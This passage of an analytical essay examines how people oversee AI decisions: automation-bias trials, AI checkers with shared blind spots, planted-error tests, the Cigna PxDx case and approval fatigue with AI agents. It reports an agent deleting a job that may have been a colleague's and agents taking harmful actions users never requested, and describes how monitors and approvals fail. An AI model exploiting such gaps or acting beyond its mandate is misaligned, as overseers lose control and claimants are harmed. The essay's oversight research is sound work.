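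That figure is an imprecise measure of deference. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases. A doctor who rejected the AI's diagnosis and then made a different mistake would also count as deferential. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for doctors and for the public.

The heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging first. Participants who recorded their own answers still gave up correct ones as the AI got worse. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 800 assessments of possible throat disease, first alone and then with a card showing an AI's assessment. After seeing the card, they corrected 99 of their 402 wrong answers but abandoned 43 of their 398 right ones. The share of cancerous and precancerous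 growths they recognised rose from 54% to 75%. The study had no group that saw the AI's assessment first, so it shows that people can gain from AI after judging alone, but not that this order is better.

These results are compatible if answering before seeing the AI's answer helps only when reviewers have good grounds for their own answer and a disagreement has consequences. The heart-sound participants had come to doubt their own answers and could quietly switch to the AI's. In the skin study, the AI was right about four-fifths of the time, so deferring to it more would have helped people when it was right, offsetting some of the harm when it was wrong. Those who saw the AI's answer first also got a second look without it, which may have undone part of the harm. An experiment that varied what happens after a disagreement would test this explanation.

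The benefits office could give disagreements consequences by sending them to a second officer. Suppose that officers working alone are right about 95% of claims, the AI is right about 98%, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible outcomes, grant or refuse, a month's 10,000 claims would divide like this:

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 9,310 | 490 |
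| **AI wrong** | 190 | 10 |

The officer and the AI disagree about 680 claims, including 190 of the AI's 200 errors. The officer is wrong about the other 490, so always using the officer's answer would leave 500 wrong decisions. If a second officer decided the disputed claims and was always right, only the 10 claims that the first officer and the AI both got wrong would remain. In practice more would remain, because confusing files probably mislead both officers and the AI.

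At 15 minutes each, the second examinations would take 170 hours a month. The bigger drawback is that officers have to assess every claim from scratch, so the AI saves them no time. But they get practice they would miss if they only approved recommendations.

### Prompts that direct attention

A less demanding approach is to tell reviewers which recommendations deserve more suspicion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a nudge, a small change in presentation that leaves people free to decide. Like the earlier trial in Pakistan, it used doctors trained in AI and six written cases, with serious errors planted in the AI's recommendations for three. The 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case if they wished.

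The trial's control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

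The trial does not show which part of the nudge worked. The lights reminded the doctors to be careful, but also gave them new information based on the average rating of three other language models. The score also combines errors the doctors caught with good advice they wrongly rejected. Since half the recommendations were wrong, the doctors had far more errors to find than a benefits officer would.

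Each part could backfire in an office. A benchmark figure may reassure people about a system that performs worse on their own cases, as the advertised 96% apparently did in the heart-sound experiment. A green light on a wrong recommendation gives reviewers a reason not to check it.

For example, a light might turn red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones. It would mark 650 of the 10,000 claims red, including 160 with errors. This would be a good use of one officer's time, since one officer could examine nearly all of the red claims in a month, while examining every claim takes 17 officers. But the other 40 errors would be scattered among 9,350 green claims, and the other 16 officers would be less likely to find them because they would have almost no reason to expect errors there.

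### Links to the evidence

An AI can show the officer where to check its answer instead of arguing for it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with judges and lawyers at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. In these cases, a company is usually suing a person over a debt.

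The court's staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each case. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

The AI first finds the relevant pages and copies out the quotations and tables it needs. The software then looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. The AI writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the remaining passages. This protects the reviewer from invented quotations, though the AI can still misread a real one.

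In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the system and some without. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They gained most when a fact could be anywhere in a long file. For example, they made 62% fewer errors checking the debt balance and 47% fewer checking the date of the last payment. Their accuracy hardly changed when they only had to compare two short documents.

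Much of the improvement came from fewer false objections. Among cases with no minor defects, the share that students correctly accepted rose from 69% to 82%, while the share of minor defects they found rose only from 86% to 89%. With the system, they found 17 of 18 errors in the amount requested, compared with 11 without it, but their count for defects in the debtor's address fell from 13 to 12 of 19. These figures measure how well students found faults in the creditors' documents. Students also caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they sometimes followed it when it was wrong.

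No group received the recommendations without the links, so the experiment did not measure how much the links contributed. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations that people could verify reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. The students also had ten minutes for each case. Staff with four minutes might benefit more from the links because they have less time to search, or they might stop opening them.

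In theory, links should help even careful reviewers. In the example from Lijo, links that halved the average time to find an error would cut the wrong decisions a sensible reviewer lets through from 85 a month to 42, whether the AI errs 10% or 2% of the time. At the 2% error rate, the links would also slightly reduce the time the reviewer spends on each claim. Making an answer easier to check can therefore reduce final errors when making the AI more accurate would only lead reviewers to check less.

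A link can still lead an officer to the wrong evidence. If the AI cites last year's payslip, the officer may open it, confirm the figure and approve the claim without noticing the newer payslip three pages later. The screen should show the date of each document and list any others of the same kind. The system can't link to a missing document, so it needs a list of what every file must contain. The Los Angeles system similarly checked each case against fixed requirements and flagged any for which it found too little evidence.

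### A second AI as checker

A second AI can read every claim and flag recommendations that look wrong. It does not get bored, and it can compare a figure on page 2 with one on page 40 in seconds. It catches some kinds of error more reliably than others.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93 because different models found different errors. Running the same model three times revealed no new errors.

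The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and published only the best. The remaining text contained no false statement for the systems to find. In the benefits office, a file that lacks evidence of a claimant's childcare costs might look just as complete.

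Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could be numerous. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers. Together, the 11 systems made about 3,600 comments, many of them presumably duplicates, so someone who wanted to find all 93 errors they caught would have to sort through roughly 360 comments per paper. Another AI judged which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak only spot-checked its verdicts. The tests date from March and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

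Combining models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) divides AI errors into random errors, which differ between models, and common errors, which models share because they learned from similar data. Bauer argues that progress removes random errors faster, so common errors make up a growing share of those that remain. As evidence, Bauer cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

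A checker that shares the first AI's mistake will see nothing wrong. Bauer expresses the chance of establishing that the AI has failed as

*θ*(1 − *ξκ*)

Here *θ* is the chance when the checker's mistakes are independent, *κ* is the share of errors that are common, and *ξ* is how far the checker shares the first AI's blind spots, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Bauer uses the formula to work out when a client could prove that a consultant's AI had failed, but it also applies to the benefits office.

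Suppose a checker catches 90% of random errors and shares every blind spot, so that *θ* is 0.9 and *ξ* is 1. If 40 of the 200 errors a month are common, *κ* is 0.2, and the checker catches 72% of the errors, or 144, and misses 56. If a better AI makes only 60 errors, 30 of them common, the checker's catch rate falls to 45%, so it catches 27 and misses 33. Claimants are better off because fewer decisions are wrong, but the checker contributes much less.

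These numbers are invented, and Bauer has not estimated *ξ* or *κ* for any real office. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and discloses this as an interest. Litvak's results show that combining models can still help a lot, at least for planted errors. But buying the checker from a different company is not enough to make its mistakes independent. Bauer cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

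The formula matters less for checks with a definite answer, such as whether the income the AI used matches the employer's payroll records. An ordinary program can make that comparison, and it will not share a language model's blind spots. The office should use such programs wherever the rules allow, and keep the AI checker for questions that require reading.

The checker also makes mistakes, so someone still has to review its work. If officers examine only the claims it flags, the errors it misses become final decisions. If they also read the claims it passes, they are looking for even rarer errors than before. With 56 errors left among nearly 10,000 claims, the officer from the signal detection example, with a *d'* of 2, would catch about three. The same officer caught 34 of the original 200 without the checker, so the office is far better off using the checker, but the officer's review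 now adds very little. A third AI might catch a few more errors, but it could miss the same kinds as the first two. To find the errors that all of them miss, the office needs claims whose right answers it has established some other way.

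## Testing whether the review works

The benefits office can use claims with known answers to test its officers as well as its AI. It needs to because its ordinary records can look the same whether or not anybody reads the claims. *Human in the Loop* (2026), an article by Kovrr, which sells software for managing AI, points out that a review that has become a formality still produces approvals, timestamps and sign-offs. Unlike a broken encryption system, an officer who stops reading claims doesn't trigger an error message.

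### Override rates, review times and written reasons

The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose an officer reviews 588 claims in a month and overrides none. If the AI error rate is 2%, the chance that none of the claims contained an error is less than one in 100,000, so the officer almost certainly missed some. If the AI error rate is 0.1%, the chance is 56%, and the officer may have missed nothing. The office therefore needs an independent estimate of the AI error rate, such as one from a sample check, before it can judge a low override rate.

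A normal override rate is also weak evidence that review works. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who overrides 2% at random has the same rate as a perfect officer. Over 10,000 claims, the random officer's 200 overrides would correct about 4 errors and create about 196. If a second officer decides the overridden claims again, the office can learn how many overrides were right, but not how many errors the first officer accepted.

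Kovrr also suggests comparing officers' override rates with each other and watching for a decline over time. The comparison is unreliable because the numbers are small. A perfect officer would override about 12 claims in an average month, but chance could easily make it anything from 5 to 19. A declining rate may mean that officers have become complacent, or that the supplier has fixed some of the AI's faults.

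Review times can show that a review did not happen. If nobody could read a file in under four minutes, an officer who approved it in ten seconds did not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the officer did read it, because an officer can leave a claim open while doing something else. Averages can also mislead, since an officer who spends 30 minutes on half the claims and five seconds on the rest averages about 15 minutes. The office should instead track the share of decisions that took less time than it takes to read the file.

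Managers can also use the same review times to discourage review. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna, a large American health insurer, tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. One of them, Debby Day, said she kept finding mistakes in the files, such as the wrong name or body part, and that her bosses told her to work faster. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day corrected the file before the error could lead to a denial.

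The office could ask officers for a fact that the AI's recommendation leaves out, such as the date of the newest payslip, and check a few answers against the files. This would stop officers from copying their reasons from the AI. Kovrr recommends requiring reasons for approvals as well as overrides, and treats a phrase repeated forty times as a warning sign. But many routine claims may share the same true reason, such as "income below the limit".

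### The Cigna case

In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not cover. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

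One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a physician, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so an insurer that relied on appeals to find its errors would have missed most of them.

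Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its PxDx system let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI. It said the check happens after treatment, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and results in automatic payment of 94% of the claims checked. It also said that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

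When patients sued, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims but let others continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court rejected the argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It said that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. At that stage, however, the court had to assume that the patients' account was true. It also found that three of the six patients had not shown that PxDx had handled their insurance claims.

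In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. It also denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

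If the reported times are right, no doctor considered the individual patients, but we can't tell from the times how many denials were wrong. Matching codes against a list may not need a doctor. An insurer that believes this could say openly that software makes these decisions, instead of putting a doctor's name on the letter.

### How to plant errors

Review times can reveal that an officer is not reading the claims, but not that an officer reads them and misses the errors. To measure the catch rate, the office needs cases where it knows the recommendation is wrong.

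To find 50 real errors at an AI error rate of 2%, it would have to re-examine about 2,500 claims that officers have already reviewed, which would take 625 hours. Planting 50 errors would take only 25 hours, even if two officers first decided each of the 50 claims without the AI to make sure of the right answer.

The office should plant the kinds of error its AI makes, such as using last year's payslip or overlooking a dependent child. Some should be omissions, which are especially easy to miss. The test results apply only to the kinds of error the office planted.

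Next, the office has to choose how many errors to plant. Planting 50 a month among 10,000 claims would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 2.5%, which should hardly change how officers work. Planting errors in 10% of claims would give a more precise result, but officers would probably catch a larger share than they do when errors are rare.

The office should tell officers that the scheme exists, but not which claims it has altered. A secret test would damage trust when officers discovered it. Knowing that any claim might contain a planted error also gives officers a reason to check each one, and bonuses for catching planted errors would give them another.

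No planted error should affect a claimant. The software should hold the letter for each altered claim and send the correct decision whatever the officer does. The office should then tell the officer about the planted error, so the test also provides practice.

Suppose the officers catch 22 of the 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 44%, with a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points, or roughly 30% to 58%. This rate is for the whole office. With 17 officers, each would get only about three planted errors a month. Even after a year, when each had received about 35, the margin of error for one officer would still be plus or minus 16 points.

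The office also has to measure false alarms, which it can do by having a second officer decide every claim the first one challenged.

### What airports have learned

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for decades. Software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the screener reports a threat. It then shows the screener whether it had added one. Airports use this both to measure screeners' performance and to keep them alert, because real bombs are extremely rare.

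In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many threats each screener had to see before the scores reflected ability rather than the luck of getting easy images. With about 100, 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. Testing guidelines recommend at least 80% when a low score has consequences for the person, and the scores reached 80% after an average of 214 threats per screener.

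A benefits officer would need to see more than one planted error every working day to reach 214 in half a year. About 6% of the officer's claims would then contain a planted error, three times the share that contain a real one. The number needed may differ for benefits claims, but this suggests using planted errors mainly to measure the office as a whole. A low score for one officer is a reason to look at more of that officer's work.

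Planted errors also become less informative when reviewers find nearly all of them. As the airport's average score rose above 90%, the differences between screeners shrank, and each screener had to see 189 images to reach even the 70% standard. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had got better at finding threats or had started to recognise the images. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average approaches 90%.

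Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well screeners find real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, and those who scored higher on projected threats did better. But screeners detected a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a screener's score probably overstates the share of real items they would find.

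Some projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners judged a sample of 600 images and found visual flaws or unrealistic scenes in 34% of them, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons. Similarly, benefits officers might learn to spot a planted payslip by its font.

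Feedback can also mislead. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports that it has not projected a threat, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. If the benefits software responded to an officer's challenge with "no planted error here", the officer might drop a justified objection. The office should therefore give feedback only after it has settled the claim.

### Double review and the errors nobody found

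Planted errors test whether reviewers catch the kinds of faults the office has thought of. To estimate how many real errors remain, the office can have two officers review the same claims separately and compare what they find.

Suppose that one officer finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second officer found 20 of the first officer's 40, or half. If the second officer also found half of all the errors, then 30 is half of the total, and the total is 60. In general, if the officers find *a* and *b* errors and *m* are common to both, the estimated total is

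*a* × *b*/*m*

Suppose two officers check the same decisions. One finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, including 20 that both found. The estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60 errors. Together the officers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen. Before this calculation, a third person has to confirm that all 50 are real errors, because false alarms would distort the estimate.

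Biologists devised capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations, and software engineers adopted it to estimate how many faults inspectors have missed. El Emam and Laitenberger explain that a team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect the software again.

The calculation assumes that one officer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other officer found it, which is rarely true. Suppose that the claims contain 100 errors, and that neither officer can detect 40 of them because the files lack a document neither thought to ask for. Of the remaining 60, one officer finds 40 and the other finds 30, including 20 that both find. The formula still gives a total of 60 errors, of which 10 were missed, but the officers actually missed 50.

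Studies of software inspections have found this bias. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* tested several versions of the method on real inspection data and found that they tended to underestimate the number of faults, especially with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, proposed a method that allows for correlation between inspectors.

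The estimate can also be too high. If one officer concentrates on income and the other on residence, they will find few of the same errors, and the less their findings overlap, the more unseen errors the formula estimates. In a benefits office, though, shared blind spots are probably the bigger problem, especially if both officers see the AI's recommendation before deciding. At least the second officer should work without it. Even then, the office should treat the estimate of 10 unseen errors as a minimum.

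### Testing people without their AI checker

Officers who use a second AI to flag suspicious recommendations may do well in every test because the tool is good, and the office would not know how they would do if it failed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes testing the same people with and without their automated checker, on new cases whose answers the organisation has established independently.

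In their worked example, people challenge 5% of correct cases in both tests. Without the checker they catch 50.0% of errors, and with it they catch 91.1%. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (*d'*) of 1.645 and 2.993. In signal detection theory, independent sources of evidence add up when *d'* is squared:

| | *d'* | *d'* squared |
|---|---|---|
| People without the checker | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| People with the checker | 2.993 | 8.96 |
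| Added by the checker | | 6.25 |

The checker therefore contributes more than twice as much as the people do. Gan and Gan assume that someone without special training would achieve 0.25 of the people's 2.71, which leaves 2.46 for expertise. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, people would need expertise of 8.31, about 3.4 times as much. With the skill they already have, they could instead catch 78.9% of errors by objecting more readily and accepting a false-alarm rate of 20%.

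The organisation should also test the checker alone. If its *d'* squared is 6.25, people are using all the evidence it gives them. If people with the same checker instead caught only 85% of errors, their *d'* squared would be 7.19, so the checker would have added only 4.48 of its 6.25. The missing 1.77 might mean people defer to the checker instead of weighing its evidence against their own, or that both rely on the same clues. A checker that gives only a pass or fail, instead of a score, would also lose some information. If the checker's own *d'* squared falls when the organisation repeats the test on recent cases, the checker has become less reliable, even if it appears to be working normally.

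These tests need to be fairly large. With 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones, the standard error of *d'* is about 0.25. At that size, the true catch rate for the people without the checker could be anywhere from about 31% to 69% at the same false-alarm rate. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

Gan and Gan also simulated organisations that minimise the combined cost of errors, practice and training. With the weakest of three checkers, people and checker together caught 86.8% of errors, and people alone still caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With the strongest, people and checker together caught 99.3%, but people alone caught only 21.5% when it first failed, because the organisation had stopped giving them routine practice. People recovered most of the lost ability once they resumed training. These figures come from assumed costs and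 rates of forgetting, and no organisation has tested them, but they show how an office could have excellent results every month and still be unprepared for its checker to fail.

### Acting on the results

The office should decide in advance what catch rate it requires. Suppose it requires more than 49%, the break-even point if officers reverse 1% of correct recommendations. A result of 22 out of 50, or 44%, is below that, but the margin of error includes 49%. If officers kept catching 44%, the office would need about 400 planted errors, or eight months at 50 a month, to be fairly sure that the true rate is below 49%. If the office accepts Green's view that an agency must show that its oversight works, it should not continue unchanged just because nobody has proved that the catch rate is too low.

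If one officer repeatedly misses errors that others catch, the office should retrain that officer. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that at many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Gan and Gan describe a similar rule for American nuclear reactor operators, who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume.

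Retraining takes time, so the office should start it before the checker fails. If officers lose 10% of their ability each month and retraining takes four months to help, they need to start with 37% more ability than the job requires.

If most officers miss errors, their caseload may be too large. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two sets of 41 exam answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or on the AI's known weaknesses. The benefits office could give officers fewer claims for a month and plant errors at the same rate as before. If officers catch a much larger share of the errors, the office should reduce the caseload permanently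 by hiring more officers or reviewing fewer claims.

If officers still miss most errors after getting more time and training, the office should stop presenting their review as a protection against mistakes. Officers who examine the claims can still give reasons and listen to objections. If the review times show that nobody is examining the claims, the office should tell claimants that an AI decides their claims, and meet the legal requirements for solely automated decisions.

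## Overseeing AI agents that take many actions

An AI agent carries out a long task through many small actions, such as searching files, sending emails and changing records. Until now the benefits AI has made one recommendation per claim, which an officer could accept or challenge. Suppose the office replaces it with an agent that handles the whole claim. The agent asks the employer for a missing payslip, updates the claimant's record, works out the award and pays it. By the time it proposes an award, it has already taken most of the steps that determine the amount, so an officer who approves only the award reviews only the last step.

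A series of steps can do harm even if each one looks harmless. The agent might find two records with the same name and date of birth, merge them as duplicates, update the address and post a letter about the claimant's income. If the records belonged to two people, the agent has sent one person's details to the other. An officer who approved each step separately would have seen a routine merger, change of address and letter.

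Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the AI company's own log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been a colleague's. Someone asked to approve the deletion would have seen an action that roughly matched the user's request.

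Small error rates also add up over a long task. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), told a conference that an agent with a 0.1% error rate would succeed only about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). The exact figure is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. This assumes that any mistake ruins the task, which is too pessimistic when an agent can notice a failed step and try again. But a person checking every step would still find, on average, only one error per 1,000 steps.

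### How long careful approval takes

Many agents ask for permission before they act. If the benefits agent makes about seven requests per claim, an officer who handles 28 claims in a seven-hour day gets roughly 200 requests, or about one every two minutes.

| Time spent on each request | Time for 200 requests | Share of a seven-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17 minutes | 4% |
| 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | 24% |
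| 2 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 95% |

In thirty seconds, the officer can read a request but barely has time to open a payslip. At two minutes per request, the officer can look things up but has almost no time left for other work. The table also leaves out the time needed to return to that work after each interruption.

Two hundred a day is a realistic number for software developers, who were among the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each instruction from a user led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so five sessions a day would produce about 200 actions. The agent also wrote an average of 2,400 words per instruction, so five such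 sessions would produce 48,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read. The number of requests would be lower because some actions, such as opening a file, need no permission, but a developer who runs several agents at once would get more.

### What developers check

With this much material to review, experienced developers check selectively. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

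Much of their oversight took place before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and agreed on a plan with it. They also split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its reasoning. Some noticed trouble only because a task was taking unusually long.

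The developers did most of their checking at the end, and checked more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing the agent's code was harder than reviewing their own because they did not know it well. If they asked the agent to fix a fault, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts too.

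The developers saved time with four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and judged the work by the plan.
- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature written in a programming language that he or she had not known a month earlier.

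Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some are safer than others. Passing a test means a lot if a person has checked that the test covers what the users need, as one developer insisted. It means less if the agent wrote both the code and the test, because the agent may have misunderstood the task the same way in both. Judging an agent by its plan has a similar weakness. A benefits agent's plan might say "confirm income from the latest payslip", but an officer who reads only the plan will not notice if the agent opened last year's payslip instead.

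The interviews show how these developers say they work, but not how many errors they miss. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who leave an agent running for hours may have to supervise it differently.

### How often people approve, interrupt or switch off requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

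Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming work with the agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

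People therefore do get worse with repetition, but most of the failure was present before they had time to tire. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so breaks alone would not have fixed the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better at work.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky, on the same commands. Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The comparison does not cover false alarms, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work without interruptions. In August it made auto mode the default for individual and team plans, though it still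 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data from real use suggest the same, but less conclusively. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

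People reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does, while a single command may mean little without the steps around it. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound but not what the user wanted. Even so, the gap suggests that people pay more attention when asked a question they can answer.

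Experienced users also supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

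Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be partly true, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that people were steering the work, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous action in time.

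### The case for fixed limits

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that having people approve each of an AI agent's actions fails because they get worse at it with repetition. He told the technology news site The Register that they start by doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

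Brandwine would replace these approvals with "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the records show that it acted on behalf of a particular employee. If the agent causes an outage, the employee who started it is responsible, even though nobody approved the individual step. Tight limits on what the agent can do are meant to keep that responsibility manageable.

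AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends enforcing limits through ordinary software outside the agent that controls which tools, operations and data it can use. Instructing the agent to stay within limits is not enough, because a language model does not follow instructions reliably. The benefits office could, for example, block the agent from deleting a document or changing a claimant's bank details. Such a block works equally well however many actions the agent takes in a day.

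A fixed limit does not prevent wrong actions that fall within it. If the agent may pay up to £500 a week, the software will stop a payment of £5,000 but not one of £300 to somebody who should get £200. Limits can reduce the damage an agent does, but someone still has to find the errors they allow.

Amazon sells services for running agents, and Hembree points out that human approval of every action would slow its customers down. After outages that internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal page. Amazon therefore still relies on people to catch some mistakes. This does not contradict Brandwine's argument, because an engineer who examines a finished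 change sees much more than someone approving one command.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees that constant approvals do not keep people safe, but notes that Anthropic's automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also supports limits on agents, and would rather run them without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### The case for redesigning agents around their overseers

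In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) agree that current approvals fail but draw a different conclusion. They argue that developers have designed agents around the agent's work and left users to cope with the checking. Users must pursue their own goals while following the agent's plan, judging each step and foreseeing its consequences. "Approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, is a predictable result. Long use can also erode the skills that checking requires.

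They worry that poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers may train agents on users' approvals, treating each one as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure whether it has happened.

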